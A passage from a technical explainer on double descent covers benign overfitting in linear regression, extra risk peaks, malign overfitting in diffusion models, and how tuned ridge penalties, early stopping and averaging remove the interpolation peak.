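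This is better evidence than the polynomial study, since the widths extend well past the threshold. By contrast, the digit networks of Belkin and his co-authors had a peak at around 50 hidden units. Several differences could explain this. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos stopped training at convergence or once training error reached zero, whereas Belkin and his co-authors kept training their overparameterized networks. They also used squared loss, which has a higher threshold than classification error.

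According to Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, 10 hidden units or fewer were enough to fit every training set perfectly. For the full 60,000 digits, a network with 7,960 parameters would have to fit more than seven times as many examples, which is possible only because the labels follow the images so closely. Such clean data leave little noise for a barely interpolating network to absorb. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that label noise strengthens the peak in test risk, and that deep networks do not always have a peak without it. A threshold at 10 units or fewer also leaves at most nine widths, from 2 to 10, where a peak might be found. If the harmful window is as narrow as it is in low-noise linear regression, a sweep with widths spread across several orders of magnitude could miss it.

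## How low the second descent goes in very large models

Well past the peak, test risk depends on how much the fitted noise affects predictions for new inputs and on how much of the signal the fit keeps. In the running example at p = 1,000, the fitted noise adds little to test risk, but the fit loses most of the signal, so test risk stays far above the low point of the U. Other interpolating models come much closer to the noise floor, and some approach it as n grows.

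### Harmless interpolation in linear regression

Suppose that 5 features with variance 1 carry the whole signal, and 10,000 others, each with variance 0.001, are unrelated to the output. With 100 training examples, the minimum-norm interpolator uses mainly the strong features for the signal, because they need much smaller coefficients to produce the same prediction. It fits the remaining noise with the weak features. Because there are so many weak features, the weak parts of any two examples are nearly perpendicular, and the model can correct one training prediction almost without changing the others. The weak part of a new example is also nearly perpendicular to those of the training examples, so the corrections barely affect its prediction and add only about 100/10,000, or 1 per cent, of the noise variance to test risk.

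The weak features also act as a ridge penalty on the strong ones. Each example's weak part has a squared length of about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, which shrinks the strong coefficients to about 100/(100 + 10) of their true values.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found the general condition. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the features along their principal directions. Two "effective ranks" measure how many directions remain after the first k:

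- r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)/λ_{k+1};
- R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)²/(λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …).

If all the remaining variances are equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise then adds

σ² · (k\*/n + n/R_{k\*})

to test risk. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k\* coefficients, and the second is the effect of the noise that the remaining directions absorb. The signal survives if r₀/n is small, with the largest variance scaled to 1. Bartlett, Long and colleagues call the covariance benign if r₀/n, k\*/n and n/R_{k\*} all approach zero as n grows.

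The theorem does not specify b, so the table sets b = 1 for illustration:

| Variances of the features | n | r₀/n | k\*/n | n/R_{k\*} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of size 1, and n² of size n^(−3/2) | 100 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| 1/i² for i = 1, 2, 3, … | 100 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| 25n of size 1 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0.04 |
| | 10,000 | 25 | 0 | 0.04 |

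The first spectrum extends the example above to other sample sizes, and it meets the condition. The spectrum 1/i² fails because k\* grows in proportion to n, so the model always estimates about as many coefficients as it has examples. With 25n equal variances, the ratio in the running example at p = 1,000 and n = 40, the noise does little harm but the signal is lost. Equal variances can never meet the condition, because it requires r₀ to be much smaller than n and R₀ to be much larger, and here both equal p.

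Very few infinite spectra qualify if they stay fixed as n grows. Among those of the form 1/(k^α · ln^β(k + 1)), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 do, where the variances decline just fast enough to have a finite sum. Even then, the harm from noise fades slowly. For β = 2 it shrinks roughly as 1/ln n, so going from a thousand examples to a million only about halves it.

Many more spectra qualify if the number of dimensions can grow with n. Bartlett, Long and colleagues take variances that fall exponentially and add the same small variance to each of p directions. Interpolation is then harmless exactly when p grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. All these results are for the coefficient vector with the smallest Euclidean norm. For other norms, such as the sum of absolute coefficients, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and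 Distributions* (2026) finds that results can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian features.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify training procedures by the limit of their expected test risk as n goes to infinity:

- *benign* if the limit is the noise floor;
- *tempered* if the limit is finite but above the noise floor;
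- *catastrophic* if the limit is infinite or, in classification, no better than random guessing.

The same problem can give all three results, depending on how the model grows with n. Suppose the running example has infinitely many features. Choosing p at the low point of the U brings test risk down to 0.25 in the limit, which is benign. Always using p = 2n gives a limit of about 1.32, which is tempered, and p = n gives infinite risk at every n.

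For kernel machines and linear regression, Mallinar and colleagues start from an approximation that other researchers had derived with methods from statistical physics. If v_i² is the signal along direction i, then for interpolating fits

test risk ≈ n/(n − ΣL_i²) · (Σ(1 − L_i)²v_i² + σ²), with L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ).

L_i is the share of the signal along direction i that the fit recovers, and κ is chosen so that the shares sum to n. When the variances follow a power law i^(−α) with α > 1, test risk approaches ασ². Overfitting is benign if the variances decline more slowly than these power laws, and catastrophic if they decline at least as fast as i^(−log i).

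This shows how much the running example loses by treating all features equally. If we divide the j-th feature by j, its variance becomes 1/j² and its coefficient becomes 1. This changes neither the problem nor any least-squares fit below the threshold, but it makes the minimum-norm interpolator rely more on the informative features. At p = 1,000, test risk falls from 1.839 to about 0.561 with 40 examples and from 1.679 to about 0.552 with 160. With infinitely many features, these risks would be 0.554 and 0.514, and they would approach 2σ² = 0.5 as the sample size grows. The low point of the U is still lower at both sample sizes, and its limit is half as high.

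Even benign overfitting doesn't guarantee that the second descent ends below the first low point. In the example with 5 strong and 10,000 weak features, the same approximation gives the interpolator an excess risk of 5.3 per cent of the noise variance plus 0.9 per cent of the signal. Least squares on the 5 strong features alone has an excess risk of 5.3 per cent of the noise variance and loses no signal. Both models' risks approach the noise floor as n grows, but the small model's is slightly lower, though fitting it requires knowing which 5 features to use.

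For inputs with d dimensions, the Laplace kernel's variances decline as i^(−(d+1)/d), so the formula gives an excess risk of σ²/d however large n becomes. The Gaussian kernel's variances decline faster than any power, so its interpolating fit is catastrophic. Mallinar and colleagues knew of no common kernel that is benign in a fixed dimension. The constant in the power-law result can be wrong because it depends on treating the kernel's features as Gaussian. In one dimension, the Laplace fit is still tempered, but its excess risk is 2σ²/3, while the formula gives σ². The fit approaches straight lines between neighbouring points, which average the noise of two neighbours.

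Mallinar and colleagues also trained neural networks to interpolate noisy labels on growing training sets. A wide residual network learned to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images with some of the training labels flipped. As n grew, its error on clean test images levelled off above zero. At large n, the error in their classification experiments rose about one for one with the share of flipped labels. In a simpler regression, they trained a network to learn a constant from outputs with noise of variance 1. Its test risk came close to the noise floor early in training, but rose once training risk crossed below the floor and ended at a level that hardly depended on n.

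Methods that interpolate the same data can differ greatly in test error. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026), five learners fit 4,096 examples almost perfectly, although even the best classifier would disagree with 15 per cent of the labels. The excess error was 0.5 percentage points for a random forest, 6.4 for gradient boosting, 12.5 for copying the label of the nearest example and 13.1 for a single full-depth decision tree. The fifth learner, which Nikolaou designed, memorizes the training labels but predicts new inputs by majority vote among similar examples. Its excess error was 0.1 points.

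Very wide networks may also stop interpolating once n is large enough. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyzed networks with one hidden layer that start from very small random weights. Early in training, the hidden units' weight vectors barely grow but turn towards a few directions determined by the training data. With many examples, these directions are close to those that infinite data would give, and the network behaves like a narrow one from then on.

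For a restricted class of linear problems with d inputs, they prove that once n exceeds a constant times d³ log d, the trained network stays close to ordinary least squares whatever its width. It fits little of the noise and predicts almost optimally. An exact fit exists here, unlike in the quadratic networks discussed earlier, but gradient descent doesn't find it. The proof covers only this simple setting, and the networks of Mallinar and colleagues did interpolate, so it is unclear how often gradient descent misses an available exact fit in practice.

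### Further peaks as n grows

The test risk of very large models does not always fall steadily as n grows. D'Ascoli and colleagues found a ridge of high test risk where n equals the input dimension d, as well as at n = p. They explain it by splitting each hidden unit's output into a linear function of the inputs and a remainder that behaves like independent noise. However many units there are, their linear parts span only d dimensions. At n = d, the training examples barely vary along one of these dimensions, just as at the threshold of a linear regression with d features. The remainders add some variation along it, which limits the size of the coefficients and therefore the height of the peak.

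The peak at n = d appears only when the units are nearly linear and the labels are very noisy. Linearity can be scored from 0 for the absolute-value function to 1 for a straight line. ReLU, the most common activation function, scores 0.5, and the hyperbolic tangent scores about 0.92. In random-feature models, d'Ascoli and colleagues saw both peaks only when the score was above about 0.8 and the noise was stronger than the signal. The peak at n = d comes entirely from label noise, unlike the peak at n = p.

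When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained small networks on real images from CIFAR-10, test risk was high over a broad range of n below d, with no clear peak at n = d. With hyperbolic tangent units, this range contained two peaks, at about 1 and 3 per cent of d. The researchers attribute the two peaks to the uneven variation of image data, and compare them with those of a linear regression on 30 inputs, 15 of which have ten times the variance of the others. The regression's test risk peaks at 15 examples and again at 30.

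The main peak also moved. For a network with p parameters, it occurred at a sample size n proportional to p^α, with α below 1. The number of parameters at the peak therefore grows faster than n, whereas in linear regression it grows in proportion to n.

Kernel machines correspond to infinitely many features, so they have no peak at n = p, but they can have a whole series of peaks at smaller n. Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2019), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants*, considered kernels that depend on the inner product of two inputs. For n between d^k and d^(k+1), where k is a whole number, they prove that the excess risk is at most a constant times

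d^k/n + n/d^(k+1).

This bound is high near each power of d and lowest halfway between two powers on a logarithmic scale. With 100 input dimensions, the expression is about 1 at n = 100, 0.2 at n = 1,000, 1 at n = 10,000 and 0.2 at n = 100,000. The number of distinct polynomial terms of degree k is also of order d^k. When n reaches that number, the data are just enough to determine the coefficients of those terms, and small errors in them have a large effect. With many more examples, the terms are easy to estimate, while terms of higher degree absorb the noise.

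This is only an upper bound, and Liang and colleagues did not prove a matching lower bound. But when they measured the variance of the fit for 5,000 examples in different numbers of dimensions, they found peaks at the predicted places. *A Geometrical Analysis of Kernel Ridge Regression and its Applications* (2024) shows that between the peaks, when n is much larger than d^k and much smaller than d^(k+1), the error approaches the size of the part of the true function that has degree above k, so the noise no longer matters.

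On the plane of n and p, with n on the vertical axis, the peaks lie along these lines:

| Line | Direction | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| n = p | diagonal | linear regression and random features; networks often have a similar ridge |
| n = d, for p above d | horizontal | random features and small networks, with nearly linear units and strong noise |
| n near d, d², d³, …, for p far above n | horizontal | kernel machines |

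A complexity curve crosses the diagonal once but runs parallel to the horizontal lines, so if n lies on one of those lines, test risk is higher along the whole right-hand part of the curve than it would be for a somewhat smaller n. Some complexity curves also have other features. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* reports two peaks for some data sets and, for gene-activity data with little or no noise, a "final ascent" in which test risk rises again in the largest models.

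### Particle-physics data

On real data, the second descent can end above or below the first low point. Vigl and Heinrich (2025), in *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*, trained transformers to estimate the momentum of jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, from their particles' tracks. They used 40,000 simulated jets, varied network width from 4 to 2,048, and trained for up to 4,000 epochs. Test risk peaked where the networks could only just fit the training set and then fell again, but it did not fall below the low point of the smaller networks.

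They got the same result when they classified simulated collisions into 4 or 15 types and trained far past the interpolation threshold. When they instead used each network as it was at the epoch with the lowest test risk, the peak disappeared with 3,000 collisions, and performance improved steadily with network size. With 150,000 collisions, a peak remained near the threshold, but the largest networks, with up to a billion parameters, clearly beat the small ones.

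The peak returned in the larger experiment, but more data may not be the reason, because the networks there also had 16 layers instead of 3. Choosing the epoch by test risk makes all the results look somewhat better than they would on fresh data.

### Image diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To train one, engineers add noise to real images and fit a network that predicts the noise, which is a regression with squared error. Very large models do well in many regressions, but large diffusion models tend to overfit badly and reproduce their training images. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*.

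From a training image x, they make a noisy version

y = e^(−t) · x + √(1 − e^(−2t)) · ξ,

where ξ is Gaussian noise and a larger t means a noisier image. Training normally draws new noise each time the network sees an image, so by the end the network has seen each image with m different noises, where m is the number of epochs. For a standard model trained on CIFAR-10, m is about 2,000. Urfin and colleagues instead fix m noises per image in advance. The training set then consists of nm pairs, and there is a definite point at which the network can fit them all.

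The fitted network can be tested on new noise added to either the training images or new images. Only the error on new images measures test risk. On the training images, the best possible predictor is one that has memorized the training set. When the noise is light, a noisy training image is much closer to its original than to any other training image, so the best guess for the noise is the difference between the noisy image and the original, and subtracting it recovers the original exactly.

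Large networks approach this memorizing predictor. Beyond the interpolation threshold, training tends to find fits that are also accurate between the training points. In ordinary regression, this produces the second descent. Here the training points form clusters, each made up of m noisy copies of one training image. A fit that does well within the clusters accurately predicts new noise on old images, but it gets worse on new images. Urfin and colleagues call this malign overfitting.

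They derived exact curves for a random-feature model in which p hidden units with fixed random weights feed d outputs, one per pixel. It has pd adjustable weights and must satisfy nmd equations, so the threshold is at p = nm. In the limit where n, p and d grow in proportion and m stays fixed, test risk behaves as follows:

| Number of hidden units | Test risk |
|---|---|
| p below n | falls as p grows, and doesn't depend on n or m |
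| p between n and nm | rises, and depends on n only through p/n |
| p = nm | peaks at a height that doesn't depend on n |
| p above nm | falls to a plateau that doesn't depend on n |

As the number of images n grows, the first low point and the peak both move right in proportion to n, whereas in the running example the low point moves only about as fast as √n. Test risk at the low point also falls, because the initial descent continues for longer. The plateau stays at the same risk, above the low point, so very large models are at a greater disadvantage as n grows.

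Whether overfitting is harmful depends on m, the number of noise samples per image. With m = 1 the problem is an ordinary regression, and test risk peaks at p = n and then falls below its first low point. Increasing m, even to 2, lowers test risk to the left of the threshold and raises it to the right. As m goes to infinity, the peak moves beyond any finite model size, leaving a single U-shaped curve. Urfin and colleagues discuss 2026 experiments in which Marion and Wu used new noise at every step and found no peak in test risk as they enlarged the model. The loss of the peak at large m could explain this result.

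Bias, which causes much of the harm, falls at first as p grows, as in the classical account, but starts to rise again before the peak. Beyond the peak it keeps rising while variance falls, until both level off. Bias rises because the average fit approaches the memorizing predictor rather than the true one, and extra capacity cannot correct that.

Urfin and colleagues tested the theory with U-Nets, the convolutional networks common in image diffusion, using 512 to 8,192 photographs of faces reduced to 32 × 32 grey pixels. The networks had about 29,000 to 240 million parameters and were trained for 2 million steps. With 2,048 faces and 8 noise samples per face, test risk fell, rose to a peak, then fell again and levelled off above its first low point. This plateau was highest for small t, where the noise is light and the training images are easiest to tell apart.

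A U-Net's parameter count corresponds to pd in the random-feature model, so the peak should be near nmd parameters. For 2,048 faces and 8 noises that is about 17 million, which is approximately where the peak was. By the same reasoning, test risk should start to rise near nd, or about 2 million parameters. This fits the training curves, in which networks of about 1.8 million parameters were among the smallest whose test risk rose late in training.

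Urfin and colleagues varied the number of faces, with 32 noises per face. The curves nearly coincided for the smallest and the largest networks, so adding faces left the plateau almost unchanged over this range, as the theory predicts. As the number of faces grew, the peak moved to larger networks and its height changed, whereas in the theory the height stays the same. The bias also peaked before it levelled off.

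In ordinary practice, models would be far too small to reach the peak. For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels and m = 2,000, the same count gives a peak near 300 billion parameters, with the rise beginning near 150 million. Large diffusion models would then be on the rising part of the curve, as Urfin and colleagues suggest. They do not expect the count to hold in general, because the noisy copies of an image are strongly correlated and a convolutional network uses each weight at many positions. They also tested only one collection of photographs, with networks much smaller than the best current ones.

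A model can have high test risk without outputting copies. In one run with 2,048 faces and 1.8 million parameters, test risk rose late in training, yet fewer than one in a thousand generated images was a near-copy of a training image. A standard measure of image quality kept improving during the rise, but it cannot detect memorization, since a model that copied its training set would also score well. The plateau is a property of unregularized networks after very long training. A well-chosen ridge penalty in the theory and early stopping in the U-Nets each removed both the peak and the plateau, and the largest models then had the lowest test risk.

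## Regularization and averaging that remove the peak

The peak and the range of model sizes where extra data raises test risk both come from fitting noisy examples exactly. A procedure that stops short of an exact fit, or averages many different fits, can avoid both without changing the number of parameters.

### How a ridge penalty limits small singular values

Ridge regression minimizes the sum of squared training errors plus λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector. For a one-unit deviation along a direction with singular value s, least squares gives a coefficient of 1/s, while ridge regression gives s/(s² + λ), which never exceeds 1/(2√λ). With λ = 25, a direction with s = 0.1 gets a coefficient of 0.004 instead of 10.

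Ridge regression also loses some of the signal, because in a direction with singular value s it keeps only a share s²/(s² + λ) of what least squares would fit. For λ = 25, that share is 94 per cent at s = 20, half at s = 5 and almost nothing at s = 0.1.

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, worked out the best compromise for a model that contains all d features, each an independent standard Gaussian. The expected test risk is σ² plus the average, over training sets, of

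sum over directions of (λ²‖β‖²/d + σ²s²)/(s² + λ)².

The first part of the numerator is lost signal and the second is fitted noise. Each term of the sum is smallest at

λ = dσ²/‖β‖²,

whatever its singular value. The best penalty therefore grows with the noise and with the number of features among which a given signal is divided. It doesn't depend on n in this form, but many programs penalize the average squared error instead of the sum, and then the best setting is λ/n, which shrinks as the sample grows. If the features have unequal variances, the best λ depends on n in either form.

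### What tuned ridge regression guarantees

With the best λ, each term of the sum becomes σ²/(s² + λ). Adding a training example cannot lower any singular value, so no term can rise. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that tuned ridge regression never gets worse on average with more data, for any n, d, noise level and true coefficients. The same holds for any fixed λ above the best value, so for monotonicity, a penalty that is too strong is safer than one that is too weak.

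The result also has a Bayesian explanation. Independent Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so the average risk depends only on the length of the true coefficient vector. Tuned ridge regression makes the same predictions as a Bayesian who knows only the typical size of the coefficients. Sellke and Yin (2025) point out in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* that suitably defined Bayes-optimal procedures always improve with more data, on average over a correct prior.

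Sellke and Yin's theorems, whose proofs came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, are about maximum likelihood without a penalty. For a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with known mean and unknown covariance, the expected excess log-loss is infinite up to n = d + 1 and falls with every example after that. Similarly, in the running example with p fixed, unpenalized test risk falls with every example once n exceeds p + 1 and rises only at smaller n.

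Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar theorem for model size under the more restrictive assumption that the model is trained on a random projection of the inputs onto d dimensions. Tuned ridge regression then never gets worse as d grows.

Even with a tuned penalty, more data can increase test risk. In one counterexample, each input is one of two perpendicular unit vectors. The common one, with probability 0.98, always has output 1, and the rare one has output +20 or −20 at random. The noise floor is 8. With the best penalty for each sample size, test risk is below 8.157 with one example and above 8.179 with two, so the excess over the noise floor rises by at least 14 per cent. The same penalty applies to a noiseless coefficient and a very noisy one, and a sample of two can contain both inputs, while a sample of one cannot.

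For Gaussian inputs with unequal variances, they conjectured that the test risk of tuned ridge regression still never rises as n grows. In their test on a 30-feature regression like the one described earlier, the risk had two peaks without a penalty and none with tuned ridge regression. Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, proved monotonicity in the limit where n and p grow in proportion, without assuming that the true relation is linear. Their proof does not settle the finite-sample case. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) extends the limiting result to test data from a different distribution, and also proves that the risk can fail to be monotone when the penalty is badly tuned.

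There is no such theorem for neural networks. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, using several strengths of weight decay. With little or no weight decay, test error showed double descent even without added label noise. With the best weight decay for each width, test error fell almost steadily as width increased, but no single value was best at every width.

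### The running example with the best penalty

In the running example, the omitted features act as noise, so the best penalty for a model with p features is λ = p(t(p) + σ²)/h(p), where h(p) is the included signal and t(p) the omitted signal. Write r for the ratio h(p)/(t(p) + σ²). For large samples, random-matrix theory then gives

test risk ≈ (t(p) + σ²) · (1 + m),

where m is the positive solution of m² + (1 + r(n/p − 1))·m = r.

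At p = 160, the included signal is 1.639, the noise including omitted signal is 0.255, and r is 6.42. The best penalty is 24.9 at both sample sizes. With 160 examples, the equation reduces to m² + m = 6.42, so m = 2.08 and test risk is 0.79. With 40 examples, m = 5.08 and test risk is 1.55. Increasing the sample from 40 to 160 examples therefore lowers test risk again, whereas without a penalty it raises test risk from 1.57 to infinity.

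| p | n = 40, no penalty | n = 40, best penalty | n = 160, no penalty | n = 160, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 21 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 40 | infinite | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 1.42 | 1.36 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 160 | 1.57 | 1.55 | infinite | 0.79 |
| 266 | 1.69 | 1.68 | 1.29 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.68 | 1.67 |

The penalty removes the peak but leaves a U-shaped risk curve. The minimum is at about 10 features for 40 examples and 22 for 160, almost where it was without a penalty, and each feature added beyond that point makes predictions worse. The theorem on model size doesn't apply because the features are added in order of strength, not through random projections. The penalty has little effect far from the threshold.

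A penalty of 0.25·j² on the j-th coefficient, which matches how the true coefficients shrink, brings the test risk at p = 1,000 below the lowest points of the unpenalized curves. The same kind of large-sample calculation gives a risk of about 0.40 with 40 examples, compared with an unpenalized minimum of 0.460, and about 0.32 with 160 examples, compared with 0.340. Choosing this penalty requires knowing which features matter, but so does adding features in order of strength.

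*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* demonstrates the same effect with polynomials. It compares a degree-2 polynomial, a degree-15 polynomial, and a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. On three problems of varying complexity, the penalized polynomial matched or beat the other two at every training-set size. The paper also criticizes a well-known textbook example in which a Bayesian criterion selects a polynomial of intermediate degree. It attributes that choice to a prior that treats all coefficients alike, as the ordinary ridge penalty does.

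### Early stopping as a similar limit

Gradient descent from zero fits the directions with large singular values first. With very small steps and suitable units of time, training for a time t fits a share 1 − exp(−ts²) of the least-squares solution along a direction with singular value s. Stopping at t = 1/λ shrinks the fit along the directions with small singular values, which cause the peak, about as much as ridge regression with penalty λ does.

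Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that, with this matching, the error of the estimated coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression for any features. In the running example at n = p = 160, stopping at t = 1/24.9 would therefore keep test risk below 1.16.

Early stopping and a penalty can substitute for each other. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) simulates 40 examples with 100 features. When the penalty was too weak, stopping at the right time gave about the same risk as training fully with the best penalty, but stopping early did not help when the penalty was too strong.

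Choosing when to stop training can be difficult, because test risk may also fall, rise and fall again during training. *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) therefore compares the estimated loss at the proposed stopping time with its limit as training continues indefinitely, and treats stopping as beneficial only if the loss at the stopping time is lower. Early stopping does not always remove the peak across model sizes, as Vigl and Heinrich's larger particle-physics experiment showed. Still, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* suggests that early stopping and similar practices may explain why studies that scale up language models or vision transformers generally report no peak.

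### Procedures built to be monotone

Another approach is to compare a new model with the current one before replacing it. Viering, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, considered data that arrive in batches. After each batch, their main procedure trains a new model but keeps the old one unless the new one makes significantly fewer errors on held-out examples. It then adds the held-out examples to the training set.

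If the significance test has a false-positive rate of α, the probability that the model never gets worse in m rounds is at least (1 − α)^m. With α = 0.05 and 40 rounds, this lower bound is only 13 per cent. The procedure did much better in experiments, where error rose in fewer than 1 per cent of the steps on MNIST digits. The test slows learning, though, and with small held-out sets and a strict test, the procedure sometimes stopped replacing its model altogether.

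They compared it with ridge regression whose penalty was chosen on held-out data. These are the average error rates over the whole learning curve, with the share of steps at which error rose in brackets:

| Data | Ordinary least squares | Significance test | Tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| artificial data with a peak | 0.198 (31%) | 0.208 (0%) | 0.147 (43%) |
| MNIST digits | 0.42 (27%) | 0.41 (0%) | 0.35 (45%) |
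| artificial data with "dipping" | 0.49 (50%) | 0.38 (0%) | 0.49 (50%) |

Tuned ridge regression removed the peak from the average curve on the first two data sets and had the lowest average error. However, its individual runs got worse more often than those of ordinary least squares, so a smooth average curve does not guarantee a smooth curve for someone who collects data only once.

The remedy for the peak did nothing for "dipping", in which error reaches a minimum at some sample size, then rises and never returns to that minimum, however much data is added. *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020) reports that this typically happens when the training loss differs from the measure of test performance. The paper also constructs a wrapper that, with high probability, makes any learning procedure monotone while keeping essentially the same rate of improvement. Viering and Loog's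 review still asks whether monotonicity always slows learning, since the version that uses a significance test can learn more slowly.

*Mitigating multiple descents* (Patil, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that uses only part of the data when that works better. It fits models to subsamples of many sizes, averages the predictions for each size, and picks the size with the lowest error on held-out data. In the large-sample limit, the procedure's risk is no higher than the lowest risk of the original fitting method at any sample size up to n.

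In the running example at n = p = 160, fitting the minimum-norm interpolator to just 96 of the examples reduces the average test risk from infinity to 1.30. Averaging interpolators fitted to many random subsamples reduces it further. Patil and Du show that such an average approaches ridge regression on the full data, with a penalty that depends on the subsample size. Here the best penalty corresponds to subsamples of about 108 examples. A single interpolator fitted to that many examples has a test risk of 1.33, while the average over all such subsamples would have a risk of about 0.79.

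Their proof that the risk of tuned ridge regression does not increase with n uses this equivalence. For a fixed subsample size, the averaged predictor improves as n grows. A larger n also allows larger subsamples, so the risk at the best subsample size cannot increase.

### Averaging networks trained on random labels

Averaging can also remove the peak in neural networks. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) reports experiments with five-layer convolutional networks of many widths, trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with either 20 or 100 per cent of the labels replaced by random classes. For each width, eight networks were trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without weight decay, and their average test loss was measured.

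Cheng and Spiegel compared these networks with an approximately Bayesian predictor. A fully Bayesian predictor uses the training data to update a prior distribution over the weights, then averages the predictions of all networks in proportion to their updated probability. To approximate this, they added random noise to each training step, so that training moves among plausible weights instead of settling on one fit. They did eight of these noisy training runs for each width, saved ten networks from each run, and averaged the networks' class probabilities.

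At both noise levels, the test loss of single networks peaked near the interpolation threshold, while the averaged predictor's test loss had no pronounced peak. With entirely random labels, the best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth, for a loss of log 10, or 2.303 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). At width 14, single networks had a test loss of 8.659 nats and the averaged predictor had a test loss of 2.303 nats.

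The Bayesian chains in that comparison differ in more than averaging. They also have a prior, which acts like weight decay, and added noise, which works against an exact fit. A loss so close to log 10 suggests that their networks hardly fitted the random labels. In a separate test, Cheng and Spiegel averaged ordinary networks, with slightly different architecture and training. At 20 per cent label noise, the test error of averages of 32 or 64 networks fell steadily with width. With entirely random labels, averaging 16 networks made the peak in test loss smaller but did not remove it. Averaging alone therefore accounts for part of the improvement, and the prior and the added noise probably account for much of the rest.

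Their theory bounds the excess test loss of a maximum-likelihood model by the sum of four terms:

- the change in the model's excess loss when the true distribution replaces the closest one the model class can represent;
- the unavoidable cost of not knowing the parameters, for the best possible predictor in the worst case;
- the extra cost of using a particular prior;
- the largest gap between the maximum-likelihood model and the Bayesian predictor.

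The unavoidable risk never falls as the model class grows, so it cannot cause the second descent. With entirely random labels, the first term is zero because a network with zero output weights already makes the ideal prediction. Cheng and Spiegel also prove that, if the class contains the true distribution and sampling from the updated distribution is exact, the fourth term is at least the expected difference between the single model's loss and the average's.

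The inequality is established, but Cheng and Spiegel's explanation of the peak is still a hypothesis. An upper bound can be far above the loss it limits, and they did not estimate the second, third or fourth term for their networks. Their chains were finite, so the sampling was not exact. Longer chains and smaller steps changed the loss by at most 0.019 nats, which supports the comparison but does not prove that the chains had converged. They acknowledge that, with 20 per cent label noise, the first term may also contribute to the peak.

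A similar contrast appeared on MNIST between random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and a Bayesian-style sum of trees. The forests' second descent began when the number of trees increased, so the horizontal axis already partly measured averaging.

### A fault of the fitting rule or of model size

These results support the view that the peak comes from the fitting rule rather than model size. In the running example, the same 160 examples and the same 160 features give an infinite average risk with one rule and 0.79 with another. Regularization removed the peak in the diffusion networks described earlier without reducing the number of parameters, and weight decay offers the same kind of control in language models.

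The strongest objection is that nobody is given the best penalty. It depends on the noise and the signal, which are unknown, and the theorems on tuned ridge regression assume the right value. Choosing it from data uses up examples and introduces errors of its own, especially in small samples. How much those errors matter can be calculated for the running example at n = p = 160:

| Penalty relative to the best | Test risk |
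|---|---|
| 1/100 | 3.40 |
| 1/10 | 1.26 |
| 1/2 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.15 |

A penalty that is off by a factor of two raises the risk by about 5 per cent. Even a penalty ten times too weak gives a risk below 1.55, the lowest achievable with 40 examples, so a rough estimate of the penalty is enough for the additional 120 examples to help. Patil and colleagues prove more generally that using held-out data to choose among linear predictors gives a risk close to that of the best candidate. The relative error is about √(log(number of candidates)/number of held-out examples), up to constants and smaller factors. Viering and colleagues tuned ridge regression using only held-out data, and the peak still disappeared from its average curve.

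The objection is stronger for neural networks, where each candidate weight decay requires another training run and the best value changes with width. Even after regularization removes the peak, a larger model can have higher test risk. With 160 examples and the best penalty applied equally to all features, going from 22 features to 1,000 raises test risk from 0.34 to 1.67.

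## Whether parameter count is the right measure of complexity

A ridge penalty changes a model's test risk without changing its number of parameters, so two models with the same parameter count can perform very differently. Parameter count may therefore be a poor measure of complexity. If it is, the second descent may result from plotting test risk against parameter count, and so may the range of model sizes at which more data increases test risk.

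In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Alicia Curth, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argue for this view. They re-examine the 2019 experiments of Belkin and colleagues on decision trees, boosting and linear regression. Their argument has four steps:

1. In each experiment, the parameter count grew in two different ways, one after the other.
2. When only one of the two quantities grows, test error follows a U or simply falls and levels off.
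3. The peak sits where one way of adding parameters gives way to the other, and it moves if the change comes earlier.
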